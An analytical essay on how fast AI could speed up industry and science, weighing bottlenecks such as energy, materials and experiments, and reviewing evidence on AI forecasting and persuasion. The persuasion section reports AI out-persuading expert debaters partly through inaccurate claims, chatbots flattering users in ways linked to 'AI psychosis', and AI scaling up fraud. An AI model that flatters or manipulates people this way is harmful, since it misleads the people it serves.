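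All of these are rate limits, and money eases some more than others. Memory, packaging and power equipment come from factories, so customers who pay more can get more factories built, though not immediately. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) puts the time to build a power station or a high-tech factory at one to three years, not counting permits. Money does less to speed up a grid connection, which also depends on permits and the grid operator's work. A customer who pays more may only move ahead of another in the queue, without increasing the number of connections made.

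Wartime production shows how fast manufacturing can grow when money is barely a constraint. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, collects cases in which a sudden need forced manufacturers to expand. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber output went from almost no growth to 4.65-fold growth a year, yet the United States still took four years to build that industry from near zero. Governments could also redirect whole industries, which a company with a large budget cannot do.

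### Robots that build robots

Factories might multiply much faster if robots could do nearly all physical work, because an economy could then manufacture its workers as well as its machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to cause an "industrial explosion". In their example, automated factories take two years to build and three quarters of them make more factories, so the number of factories would double about every two and a half years.

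They get a faster rate by looking at profits. A robot that works around the clock could put in as many hours as five employees who each earn $50,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to buy and $25,000 a year to run, it pays for itself in a little over five months, and its owner can buy another. This calculation assumes wages stay at today's level. As robots multiplied, the price of their work would fall, and each new one would take longer to pay for itself.

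*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast physical output, rather than profit, could grow if robots did all the work and the economy reinvested what it produced. The estimate uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from every other and how much equipment each one holds. Binder finds that output would double roughly every year with the production methods of 2017, and in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Even robots and chips ten times as expensive would make little difference, because they account for a small part of total output.

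Most of the speed comes from reinvestment. Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce, because there would be nobody to run extra factories. An automated economy that put half its output into growth would double every 20 months. The one-year figure therefore applies only if the economy's owners choose to make almost nothing but machines. Growth that fast is also far outside experience. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China has sustained about 10 percent a year and reached about 15 percent at its peak.

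Energy is the sector most likely to hold such an economy back. An economy cannot keep growing faster than its power stations can produce what is needed to build more of them. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, from a series by Binder, finds that energy takes longer than any other sector to reproduce itself in this way. At present costs, an economy that gave up fossil fuels would double about every two years instead of every year.

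Growth would also start slowly. If suitable AI arrived now, Binder estimates that electricity generation would take four years to double and then two years to double again. Denain and Rivière examined the early stage of robot production, leaving out any help from the robots themselves. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. World output of precision gearboxes, which let a small motor move a heavy limb, would be enough for only about 500,000 robots a year. If robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027, manufacturers could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030. Even if each did the work of five people, 10 million robots would replace only 50 million workers, less than a third of the American labour force.

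Robots may also take a long time to become capable enough. Machines often struggle with physical skills that people find easy, which is known as *Moravec's paradox*. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) illustrates what this could mean for growth. In its example, automating mental work takes 10 times today's computing power, and automating physical work takes 100 million times today's. If computing power grows 22 percent a year, mental work is automated after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, the two steps take about 2.5 and 20 years. The figure of 100 million is also illustrative, so the example shows that a long gap is possible but not that it is likely.

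Raw materials are another possible limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider using solar panels to increase the world's energy use a hundredfold. With present designs, this would need about 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times as much as geologists have found or expect to find in usable deposits. They argue that copper is not a limit because the Earth's continental crust contains 132 trillion tonnes of it. But ordinary rock holds only about 60 grams of copper per tonne, so miners would have to process more than 200 trillion tonnes of rock to get the missing 13 billion tonnes.

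A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* raised a similar objection about gold and silver, calculating that extracting today's output from common rock would cost more than the entire economy. Binder's response to general worries about depletion is that mining makes up only about 1 percent of economic output, so even large cost increases would barely slow growth. This argument is convincing if costs rise tenfold, but not if they rise a thousandfold. For copper, much depends on whether engineers can use less of it or switch to another metal.

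### Arguing from physics to machines nobody can build yet

Known physics can also support predictions of very large change. Fruit flies have brains, digestion and limbs, yet in ideal conditions a population's total mass can double in less than a week. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this as evidence that complicated self-copying machines could multiply far faster than today's factories. Similarly, the human brain runs on about 20 watts. If computers could match that efficiency, the 55 gigawatts that data centres already use would power the equivalent of 2.8 billion brains.

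The engineer K. Eric Drexler developed this kind of reasoning into a method called *exploratory engineering*, which he applied at length in his book *Nanosystems* (1992). An engineer using this method studies machines that nobody can yet build, relying only on physics that scientists already trust, and leaves wide safety margins so that the design should still work if some estimates are wrong. The engineer aims to show that at least one version would work, and does not have to find the best one or explain how to make it.

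Drexler's main subject was *atomically precise manufacturing*, in which tiny machines build products by guiding reactive molecules into place, so that every atom is where the designer wants it. MacAskill and Moorhouse list it among the technologies that rapid progress could bring, with uses from targeted medicines to new weapons. They argue that some forms must be possible because living cells already build proteins with molecular machines.

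The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley disputed the physics in 2001, arguing that mechanical fingers for handling single atoms would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too thick to fit into the space and too sticky to release the atoms they held. Drexler answered that his designs did not use such fingers, and that enzymes bring molecules together without them. The example of the cell supports him only partly, because cells assemble proteins in water from a small set of building blocks, which does not show that a machine could assemble almost any stable structure.

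A sound design can also be useless for a long time if nobody knows how to make the tools needed to build it. For example, fruit flies show that fast copying is possible, but they don't give engineers a way to build a robot that grows from an egg. AI might shorten the search for a way to do this, though researchers would still have to test each step in the laboratory. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published calculations showing that a rocket burning liquid fuel could leave the Earth. He was right, but nobody could have predicted from his equations that the first satellite would take another 54 years.

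## Experiments and other processes that thinking cannot hurry

Rocket engineers learned much of what Tsiolkovsky's equations left out by firing engines and finding out why they exploded. Many other kinds of knowledge come only from watching something happen, which can take a long time. Biologists wait days or weeks for cells to grow, months for results in animals and often years for results in people.

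Reasoning can replace an observation when existing knowledge settles the answer. An engineer can calculate whether a steel beam will hold because earlier engineers tested many beams. But no one has yet measured the reactions involved in liver damage well enough to calculate whether a new molecule will cause it after two years of use.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

In economics, the *marginal return* on an input is the extra output from adding a little more of it while the other inputs stay the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from hiring more pilots. In October 2024, Amodei proposed applying this idea to intelligence by asking how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon.

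He listed five things that could hold back even a very intelligent AI. The first is the speed of the outside world, which matters most when each experiment depends on the result of the last. The second is missing data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, so a bigger accelerator would help them more than a cleverer theorist. The third is that some systems are chaotic, so small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only ten days. The other two are the laws of physics and human constraints such as legislation and habits.

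Amodei thinks intelligence can loosen several of these limits over time, for example through new cell tests that replace animal tests. His optimism about biology depends on such tools. He guesses that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and that AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as often. He points out that the same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck, and that many came years after they became possible. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool.

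The history of CRISPR only partly supports him. Biologists first had to find out what these odd stretches of DNA did. The clue was that they matched viral DNA, which nobody could notice until other researchers had sequenced enough viruses. In 2007, an experiment showed that they protected bacteria. A more intelligent reader might have ordered that experiment sooner, but would still have needed its results.

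### Steps in series

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with three years spent finding and designing it and seven on trials. If AI makes the first part a hundred times faster, those three years shrink to 11 days. The whole process then takes 7.03 years, which is only 1.42 times faster. Making the first part ten times faster would speed up the whole process 1.37 times, and making it infinitely fast would speed it up 1.43 times.

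Computer engineers call this *Amdahl's law*, after Gene Amdahl, who used the reasoning in 1967 to show how little a computer might gain from extra processors. If a fraction *p* of a process's time is spent on work that becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. However large *s* becomes, the overall speedup stays below 1/(1 − *p*).

Design took up very little of the time needed to develop Moderna's covid-19 vaccine. The company settled on a design two days after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the vaccine that December, so even a perfect designer could have saved only two days.

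The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) applies similar reasoning to a research budget in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. His model has three main quantities: the share of tasks that machines do, how good they are at those tasks, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress. A small improvement in the machines speeds up research in proportion to their share of spending. If they account for 30 percent of a laboratory's costs, making them 10 percent better speeds up its work by about 3 percent.

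His formula also gives an upper limit on the gains from arbitrarily good machines. If machines do 30 percent of the tasks and nothing can make up for a shortage of the others, a research dollar achieves at most 1.43 times as much as with people doing everything, which matches the drug example. With an elasticity of substitution of one half, the limit is about 2. If machines do 90 percent of the tasks, the two limits rise to 10 and 100. Once AI is very good at some tasks, taking over new ones therefore matters much more than improving further at the old ones.

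Research budgets are more flexible than schedules. A laboratory that saves money on design can spend it on more experiments, but the months it saves cannot shorten the time before a patient in a clinical trial has a fracture.

### Changing the slow step

In the ten-year example, nearly all further gains must come from the trials. Halving their length would make the whole process 2.8 times faster than originally, and cutting it to one year would make the process 9.7 times faster. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect a small benefit. He cites the covid vaccines, which he says took nine months to approve and could have taken about two months.

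Those trials were quick partly because the vaccines worked so well, as his argument requires. But the disease was also spreading fast, so enough of the tens of thousands of volunteers were infected within months to compare the groups. Outcomes don't accumulate that quickly in osteoporosis trials, so better drugs should shorten trials a great deal for some diseases and very little for others.

Running experiments side by side also saves time, but the number of extra experiments this requires depends on how they are connected. A chemist who has four options at each of five stages can test four at once, keep the best and move on, which takes 20 experiments in five rounds. Testing every combination at the start takes one round but 1,024 experiments. AI could reduce the number of rounds with fewer extra experiments by choosing better ones. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues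 that, even where physical experiments limit the pace of research, AI can compare earlier results with a hypothesis on a scale no individual could match, to improve the next experiment.

Simulation could remove some steps. If animal tests and early human trials took three of the seven years, and a computer model of the body replaced them, the drug would arrive about 2.5 times sooner than before. But someone has to build that model from real measurements, and Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the data for simulating large or complex experiments are hard to get.

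A commenter in the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that anyone can be confident such delays are unavoidable, because AI could put more thought into the problem than civilisation has ever put into anything. But a forecast of medical progress needs an estimate of how much shorter trials will become, and this argument doesn't provide one.

### Chess and driving

Narayanan and Kapoor compare tasks a computer can practise by itself with tasks it has to practise in the world. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero started with little more than the rules of chess and played against itself. It learned from the results, and the improved version played the next games. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, it became better than any human in history in three hours.

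Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop. Better software let developers test the cars in more realistic traffic, which produced better data, which improved the software. This took more than two decades because a mistake on the road, unlike a lost game of chess, can kill someone, so developers could expand the driving only a little each round. Real streets also produce problems that few people would think to simulate. Second Thoughts describes a group of Waymo cars that crowded into a car park at night and kept honking at one another.

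Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever AI needs new knowledge about people and organisations, such as the effects of drugs or economic policy. They argue that societies will not and should not let developers quickly expand the experiments needed to gain that knowledge.

The AI Futures Project's reply about teenage drivers, some of whom drive passably after 10 or 20 hours at the wheel, depends on *data efficiency*, meaning how much a learner gets from each example. The group thinks data efficiency can improve along with the rest of AI, and sees no reason for it to stop at the human level. It applies the same argument to social knowledge. ChatGPT already had a few hundred million conversations a day in 2025, and an efficient enough learner might learn from them what others would need an experiment to discover.

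A teenager has also watched the world for some 16 years before the first lesson, so 20 hours understates the data involved. But an AI system can draw on earlier training too, and the reply is convincing about how long it takes to learn to drive.

AI can shorten the time it takes to learn to drive more than the time it takes to prove that a new driver is safe. Americans drive very roughly 100 million miles for each death on the road. To show with 95 percent confidence that a new kind of car is no more deadly, its makers would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash, however quickly the software had learned. A thousand cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would take six years. Twenty thousand cars would take less than four months, but they would expose far more people to a car not yet shown to be safe. Minor crashes are more common and could give an earlier answer, if they predict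 fatal ones well. Teenagers don't have to provide such proof because insurers already know how millions of earlier teenagers drove.

### More ideas than experiments

If AI speeds up thinking more than testing, untested ideas should pile up. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech published in September, looked for signs of this. It surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and compiled an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models.

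The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of this time back into research. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years to a later stage of the work, such as experiments or data collection. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 percent said it had shrunk.

These answers fit the prediction, but they are weak evidence of the effect's size. Hall notes that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. The figures are also based on the scientists' impressions, and a backlog can grow for other reasons, such as a cut in a laboratory's budget. Some of the quarter of scientists whose backlogs shrank may have used AI to test ideas or discard bad ones.

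A longer backlog of hypotheses may even be useful if it lets laboratories choose better ones to test. A laboratory that runs ten experiments a year, and is right about one hypothesis in ten, makes about one discovery a year. If AI helps it pick hypotheses of which three in ten are right, it makes about three with the same equipment. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) recommends choosing what to pursue by its plausibility, its cost and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. It is unclear whether the new hypotheses are good enough for this. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study did not examine their quality, though he suspects that many are worth considering.

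Scientists spend part of the time that AI saves them checking its output. Of those who save time, 46 percent spend more than a quarter of it on verification, which would be nearly two hours a week for someone with the average saving. In biology, verifying a prediction often means doing the experiment, and AI has so far done little to speed that up. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* cites a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders by the Pistoia Alliance, a life-sciences group. Of these leaders, 54 percent saw AI delivering value in regulatory submissions and reporting, and 1 percent saw it doing so in the wet lab, where scientists handle chemicals and living material. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that laboratory robots are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

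*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of academics who use ChatGPT, found that 98 percent of survey respondents nonetheless expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT.

In 2026, AI advanced fastest in mathematics, where checking a result needs no experiment. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language, and a computer can then confirm that each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. An AI system can try many arguments, discard those that fail and learn from those that pass, much as AlphaZero learned from its games. The AI that solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours did not have to wait for experiments, so its success is poor evidence of how soon AI will cure a disease. Fields that rely on computation fall between mathematics and medicine.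 Codreanu told Gamble that researchers in these fields can test ideas entirely on a computer, though they still need processing power and good data. The same is true of most experiments on AI itself.

### A century of technology in a decade

AI could also remove the limit on the number of researchers, because a company with enough chips can run more copies of the AI. Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming* predicts that this will let science pursue many more questions in parallel. MacAskill and Moorhouse quantify a similar idea in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* and conclude that AI would more likely than not bring a century of technological progress within a decade.

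MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that total research effort would have to grow at least 600-fold to fit a century of progress into a decade. Their model allows for two kinds of diminishing returns: discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, and researchers who work at the same time get in each other's way. A rough calculation shows why tenfold growth would not be enough. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year, which would multiply it by 50 over a century. If the last discoveries of that century require this larger effort and have to come ten times as fast, effort must reach about 500 times its present level. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches that of humans.

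The estimate so far covers only thinking. To allow for experiments and equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse round the required growth in research effort up to 1,000-fold and multiply it by ten. Projected growth still exceeds this higher requirement a thousandfold. But the allowance assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for a slow experiment, which it can't when steps must happen one after another. A process with seven years of fixed trials takes at least seven years, whether research effort grows 10,000-fold or ten-million-fold. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to eliminate nine tenths of the original time. In Jones's more flexible model, with an elasticity of substitution of one half, the same speed-up requires extremely capable machines to do at least 68 percent of the tasks. The claim therefore depends less on how fast AI research effort grows than on how much of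 research consists of waiting, which MacAskill and Moorhouse do not measure.

One of MacAskill and Moorhouse's replies is that overall progress is an average, so fast fields can compensate for slow ones. Suppose a fifth of progress comes from fields that need no experiments, and everything else continues at today's pace. That fifth would have to move 46 times faster to raise the average to ten times today's pace. Mathematics and software might manage this, but people would hardly call the result a century of technological progress if medicine and energy had advanced by only ten years. The technologies that MacAskill and Moorhouse list for the past century include jet aircraft, penicillin and satellites, all of which required extensive physical testing.

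Their other main reply is that AI could help researchers get more out of the slow steps. It could do the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the most useful experiments, and the rewards would attract money for more laboratories and, later, robots to run them. Researchers could then learn much more in each round of experiments, but each round would still take time.

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine compressing the technological progress of 1925 to 2025 into ten years, which would leave about 200 days between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic bomb test. The real interval was six and a half years. Better physicists might have shortened it considerably, but the first large reactor at Hanford, in Washington state, which made plutonium for the bomb, alone took about a year to build. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a high-tech factory still takes one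 to three years to build, so a decade has room for three to ten such projects in a row. A rich country could build fifty at once and gain fifty technologies, if none of them depended on another.

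## Human limits: forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that a superhuman AI would not surpass people early at forecasting elections or changing minds. One might expect it to, because both tasks consist of reading, reasoning and writing, and neither requires a factory or a laboratory.

AI as Normal Technology repeats a prediction that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. It makes the same prediction about persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". An AI that forecast only as well as trained humans would therefore fit the prediction. So would an AI that was far better than people at changing opinions but not much better at getting people to act against their own interests.

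Narayanan and Kapoor contrast forecasting with chess, where a program can win by examining far more moves than a person can. They doubt that extra calculation helps in the same way in forecasting, and think a trained team with fairly simple software can already predict almost as well as the evidence allows. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, counted their claims about forecasting and persuasion among those that events had already disproved or soon would.

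### Error that no forecaster can remove

Even the best possible forecaster would make some error, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the best human forecasters are already close to this *irreducible error*. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower scores are better.

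Suppose that, on all the evidence anyone could gather, a candidate has a 70 percent chance of winning. A perfect forecaster says 70 percent and scores 0.09 if the candidate wins and 0.49 if the candidate loses, which averages 0.21. A forecaster who says 60 percent averages 0.22. If the best humans are as good as the second forecaster, even a perfect AI can improve on them by only 0.01.

A gain that small can still be worth a lot of money. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens. This candidate's contract is worth 70 cents on average, so a buyer who knows the true chance and pays 60 cents can expect a profit of 17 percent. Luck affects each result so much that researchers would need more than 300 questions like this one to detect the difference between the two forecasters.

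Weather forecasting has a different kind of limit, the chaotic growth of small errors, which Amodei listed among the obstacles to even a very intelligent AI. Suppose a temperature forecast starts with an error of 0.1°C that doubles every two days. After ten days the error is 3.2°C and the forecast is of little use. Measurements a thousand times better would cut the initial error to 0.0001°C. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, so the error would take about 30 days to reach 3.2°C, 20 days longer than before. Another thousandfold improvement would add only another 20 days. Real weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times.

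Political events do not seem to become unpredictable in the way weather does. The newspaper also describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues of *superforecasters*, the people with the best forecasting records. They predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. If errors in political forecasts doubled every two days, those extra 240 days would have required information about 10³⁶ times more precise. Skill evidently matters much more in politics than it could in a system that chaotic. The weather example is therefore poor evidence that the best human forecasters have reached their limit, and only a contest with a better forecaster could show how much improvement is possible.

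### AI against expert forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the superforecasters were still modestly ahead. By July 2026 several systems had likely caught up, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

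Half of the test consists of questions generated from data series such as share prices. AI matched the superforecasters on these questions in May. The other half comes from prediction markets and similar platforms, and often concerns one-off events. In July, a system from Cassi AI became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on this half. The system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

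The institute said the overall results fit parity better than an AI lead. It also warned that its human forecasts date from 2024. The AI systems answer newer questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty, and this adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, gave this weakness more weight in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. It cited a randomised trial in which teams consistently beat individuals. The company has a commercial interest in the result, but its objection applies directly to the 2025 prediction, which specified teams. Many of the questions also have little to do with geopolitics, such as one from a prediction platform about whether Messi would score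 more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for questions that come from prediction platforms, and the answers of GPT-4.5, an older model, correlated with those prices at 0.994. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market price. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate, and none was clearly more accurate after correcting for the number of comparisons.

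Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, came closest to beating the market. On an index where someone who always answers "50 percent" scores 50, a forecaster who repeated the market price would score about 71. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. So most AI systems added nothing to the market price, but the best one apparently added about as much as the superforecasters did. The human score rests on only 57 resolved market questions, too few to reveal a small lead on either side. In a survey quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some superforecasters also cautioned that the institute tests so many AI systems that one could eventually come out ahead by chance.

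Contests on the forecasting platform Metaculus do not rely on old human forecasts. In September 2026 AI systems came first, second and fifth in the platform's seasonal Metaculus Cup, which had hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, the Hindustan Times reported. But the humans who enter are not necessarily the best forecasters, and the forecasts extend only about four months ahead. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. He nevertheless thinks AI is now close to skilled humans at forecasting, which he had denied a year earlier.

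Metaculus also runs a stricter contest between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems, or bots. It hides the professionals' answers so the bots can't copy them, and combines each side's forecasts into a team forecast. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points per question. Metaculus reported that in spring 2026 they trailed by 1.25 points over 99 shared questions, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 points ahead. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

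*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports the newest results. The bots trailed the professionals by 0.26 points, a difference far too small to be statistically significant, and four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

These contests are closer than ForecastBench to the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, although combining ten people's answers is not the same as letting them talk to each other. Based on the spring results, AI could lead by at most about 2.4 points, roughly an eighth of the professionals' lead a year earlier. AI had therefore caught up without moving far ahead, which is consistent with the 2025 prediction.

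Irreducible error would also produce a rapid rise that levels off near the best humans. But the change from spring to summer was within the range of chance, so it could equally be a pause or continued slow improvement. People who extrapolate trends can claim success too. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says they had long expected AI to pass the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. They disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about what happens next. If AI builds a large lead over professional teams in the next few seasons, the best humans were not near the limit.

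Betting profits are weak evidence of such a lead. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, but luck probably helped, since this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. Traders also make money by beating the market price, which is different from beating a trained team. FutureSearch, whose AI came fifth in the Metaculus Cup, gained a more modest 6 percent since June on a $100,000 portfolio.

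Most of these tests involve predicting whether something will happen within a few months. Governments more often need *conditional* forecasts, which are predictions of what will happen if they choose a certain policy. Astral Codex Ten reported in November 2026 that AI had done significantly worse on such questions in a test about a year earlier, and that experts still thought it was weaker than superforecasters at answering them.

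Establishing cause and effect is harder still. The economy may be bad after a change of government because it was already failing and voters removed the old government for that reason. Researchers are testing whether AI can tell cause from effect using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes. AI forecasts over many years are almost untested because AI systems that forecast well have not existed for long enough.

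### People's guard against persuasion

How far persuasion can go depends on the listener, who decides whether to accept the message. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than most people think. They compare a message with what they already believe, weigh the reasons for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means them well. Mercier thinks people evolved to be this wary because those who believed everything would have been easy to exploit.

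Greater intelligence would bring a persuader little benefit when the listener mainly doubts the persuader's motives. If a stranger asks for your savings, for example, a more eloquent request still leaves you wondering why the stranger wants them, and it may make you more suspicious.

The same account suggests that people are easier to mislead about unfamiliar subjects, where they cannot easily check claims, and when a mistake would have no consequences for them, since they then have little reason to check. Mercier also expects good arguments to change minds, so a change of opinion does not by itself show that someone has been misled.

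### AI against debaters and fundraisers

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) compared 19 AI models on 707 political issues. The most effective strategy was to supply information, and conversations with more checkable claims changed people's views more. The study did not establish whether AI could be more persuasive than skilled human persuaders.

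Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well AI and people persuade in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, paid volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers compared each change in rating with the change after a chat with an AI about a neutral topic.

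The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a professional fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
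|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them. They could also see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. They then made about 50% more claims, but their persuasiveness did not improve significantly.

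The AI only tied with the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly their speed and message length. It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Its advantage therefore seems to come from the amount of information it can supply, and there is no sign that it argues better than a champion debater, message for message.

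This finding weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's broader reasoning. They expected few real-world tasks in which human limitations would let AI far outperform people, as it does in chess, but writing speed turned out to be such a limitation. The AI's advantage is also limited, however, because the other person has to read its messages. At 294 words per message, the AI writes about 1,900 words in a typical conversation, which take about eight minutes to read. The threefold rise from 12 claims to 37 was associated with about four more points of persuasion. If that pattern continued, tripling the number of claims again might add about four more points, but the messages would take about 24 minutes to read unless the AI put more claims into each sentence.

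The volunteers were poor at spotting false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the volunteers' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. This is a real weakness in people's ability to detect falsehoods, but Mercier's account would lead us to expect it here, since the topics were often unfamiliar to the volunteers and changing their opinions had no consequences for them. The AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about an issue.

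Most of the effect also wore off. Among participants who were surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. A campaign would need to reach people repeatedly to keep their opinions changed, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. It might also struggle to get 14 minutes of a voter's attention without paying for it.

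The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving each volunteer a £1 bonus, any part of which they could donate to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. When volunteers made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, the effect was no longer detectable.

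None of this tests what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted about persuasion. A volunteer who changes her mind about a policy has not acted against her interests. One who gives away 20 pence is slightly poorer but may be glad to have helped a child, and she has little reason to be on guard over such a small amount. A proper test would have to measure whether people ended up worse off by their own standards, for example by having an AI and a professional salesperson each try to sell them a bad investment. Ethical limits would keep the stakes low, so even that test might reveal little about how people would act with their life savings at stake.

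Hackenburg and colleagues cite other research in which AI persuaded people to buy products or believe conspiracy theories. The purchases come closer to the prediction, but only if the product was bad for the buyer and the AI was much more persuasive than a trained human would have been.

The harm that chatbots have done so far may have come from flattery and agreement rather than from attempts to persuade. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor note that "AI psychosis", which they link to chatbots that flatter and agree with their users, took most observers by surprise. Someone who is wary of a salesperson may not be wary of a companion that agrees with everything and appears to want nothing. Predictions based on people's resistance to persuaders do not cover that case.

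The number of people a swindler can reach matters as well as the swindler's skill. Suppose a swindler succeeds with one person in a thousand and spends ten minutes on each. Working eight hours a day, the swindler holds 48 conversations and finds about one victim a month. An AI that was no more persuasive but held 10,000 conversations a day would find about ten victims a day. The 2025 prediction could therefore be correct about persuasive skill even if fraud increased enormously.

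### Human ability with tools

Scott Alexander, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never selected people for good Brier scores, so there is no reason to think human scores are the best possible. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *AI as Normal Technology* that they had not meant biological ability. People forecast elections with polls, statistics, training and software, and get better as these improve. The irreducible error can change too. In the earlier example, forecasters with better polls might learn that the candidate's chance was really 90 percent, and a perfect forecaster's average score would then fall from 0.21 to 0.09. AI can contribute to such improvements, so progress in AI often raises human performance too.

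This answers the point about evolution, but it makes the prediction harder to test. A team allowed to consult the best AI forecaster can always match it by copying its answers, so the AI could never outperform the team. Narayanan and Kapoor partly avoid this problem by specifying simple tools, but they also count AI among the tools that make human intelligence special.

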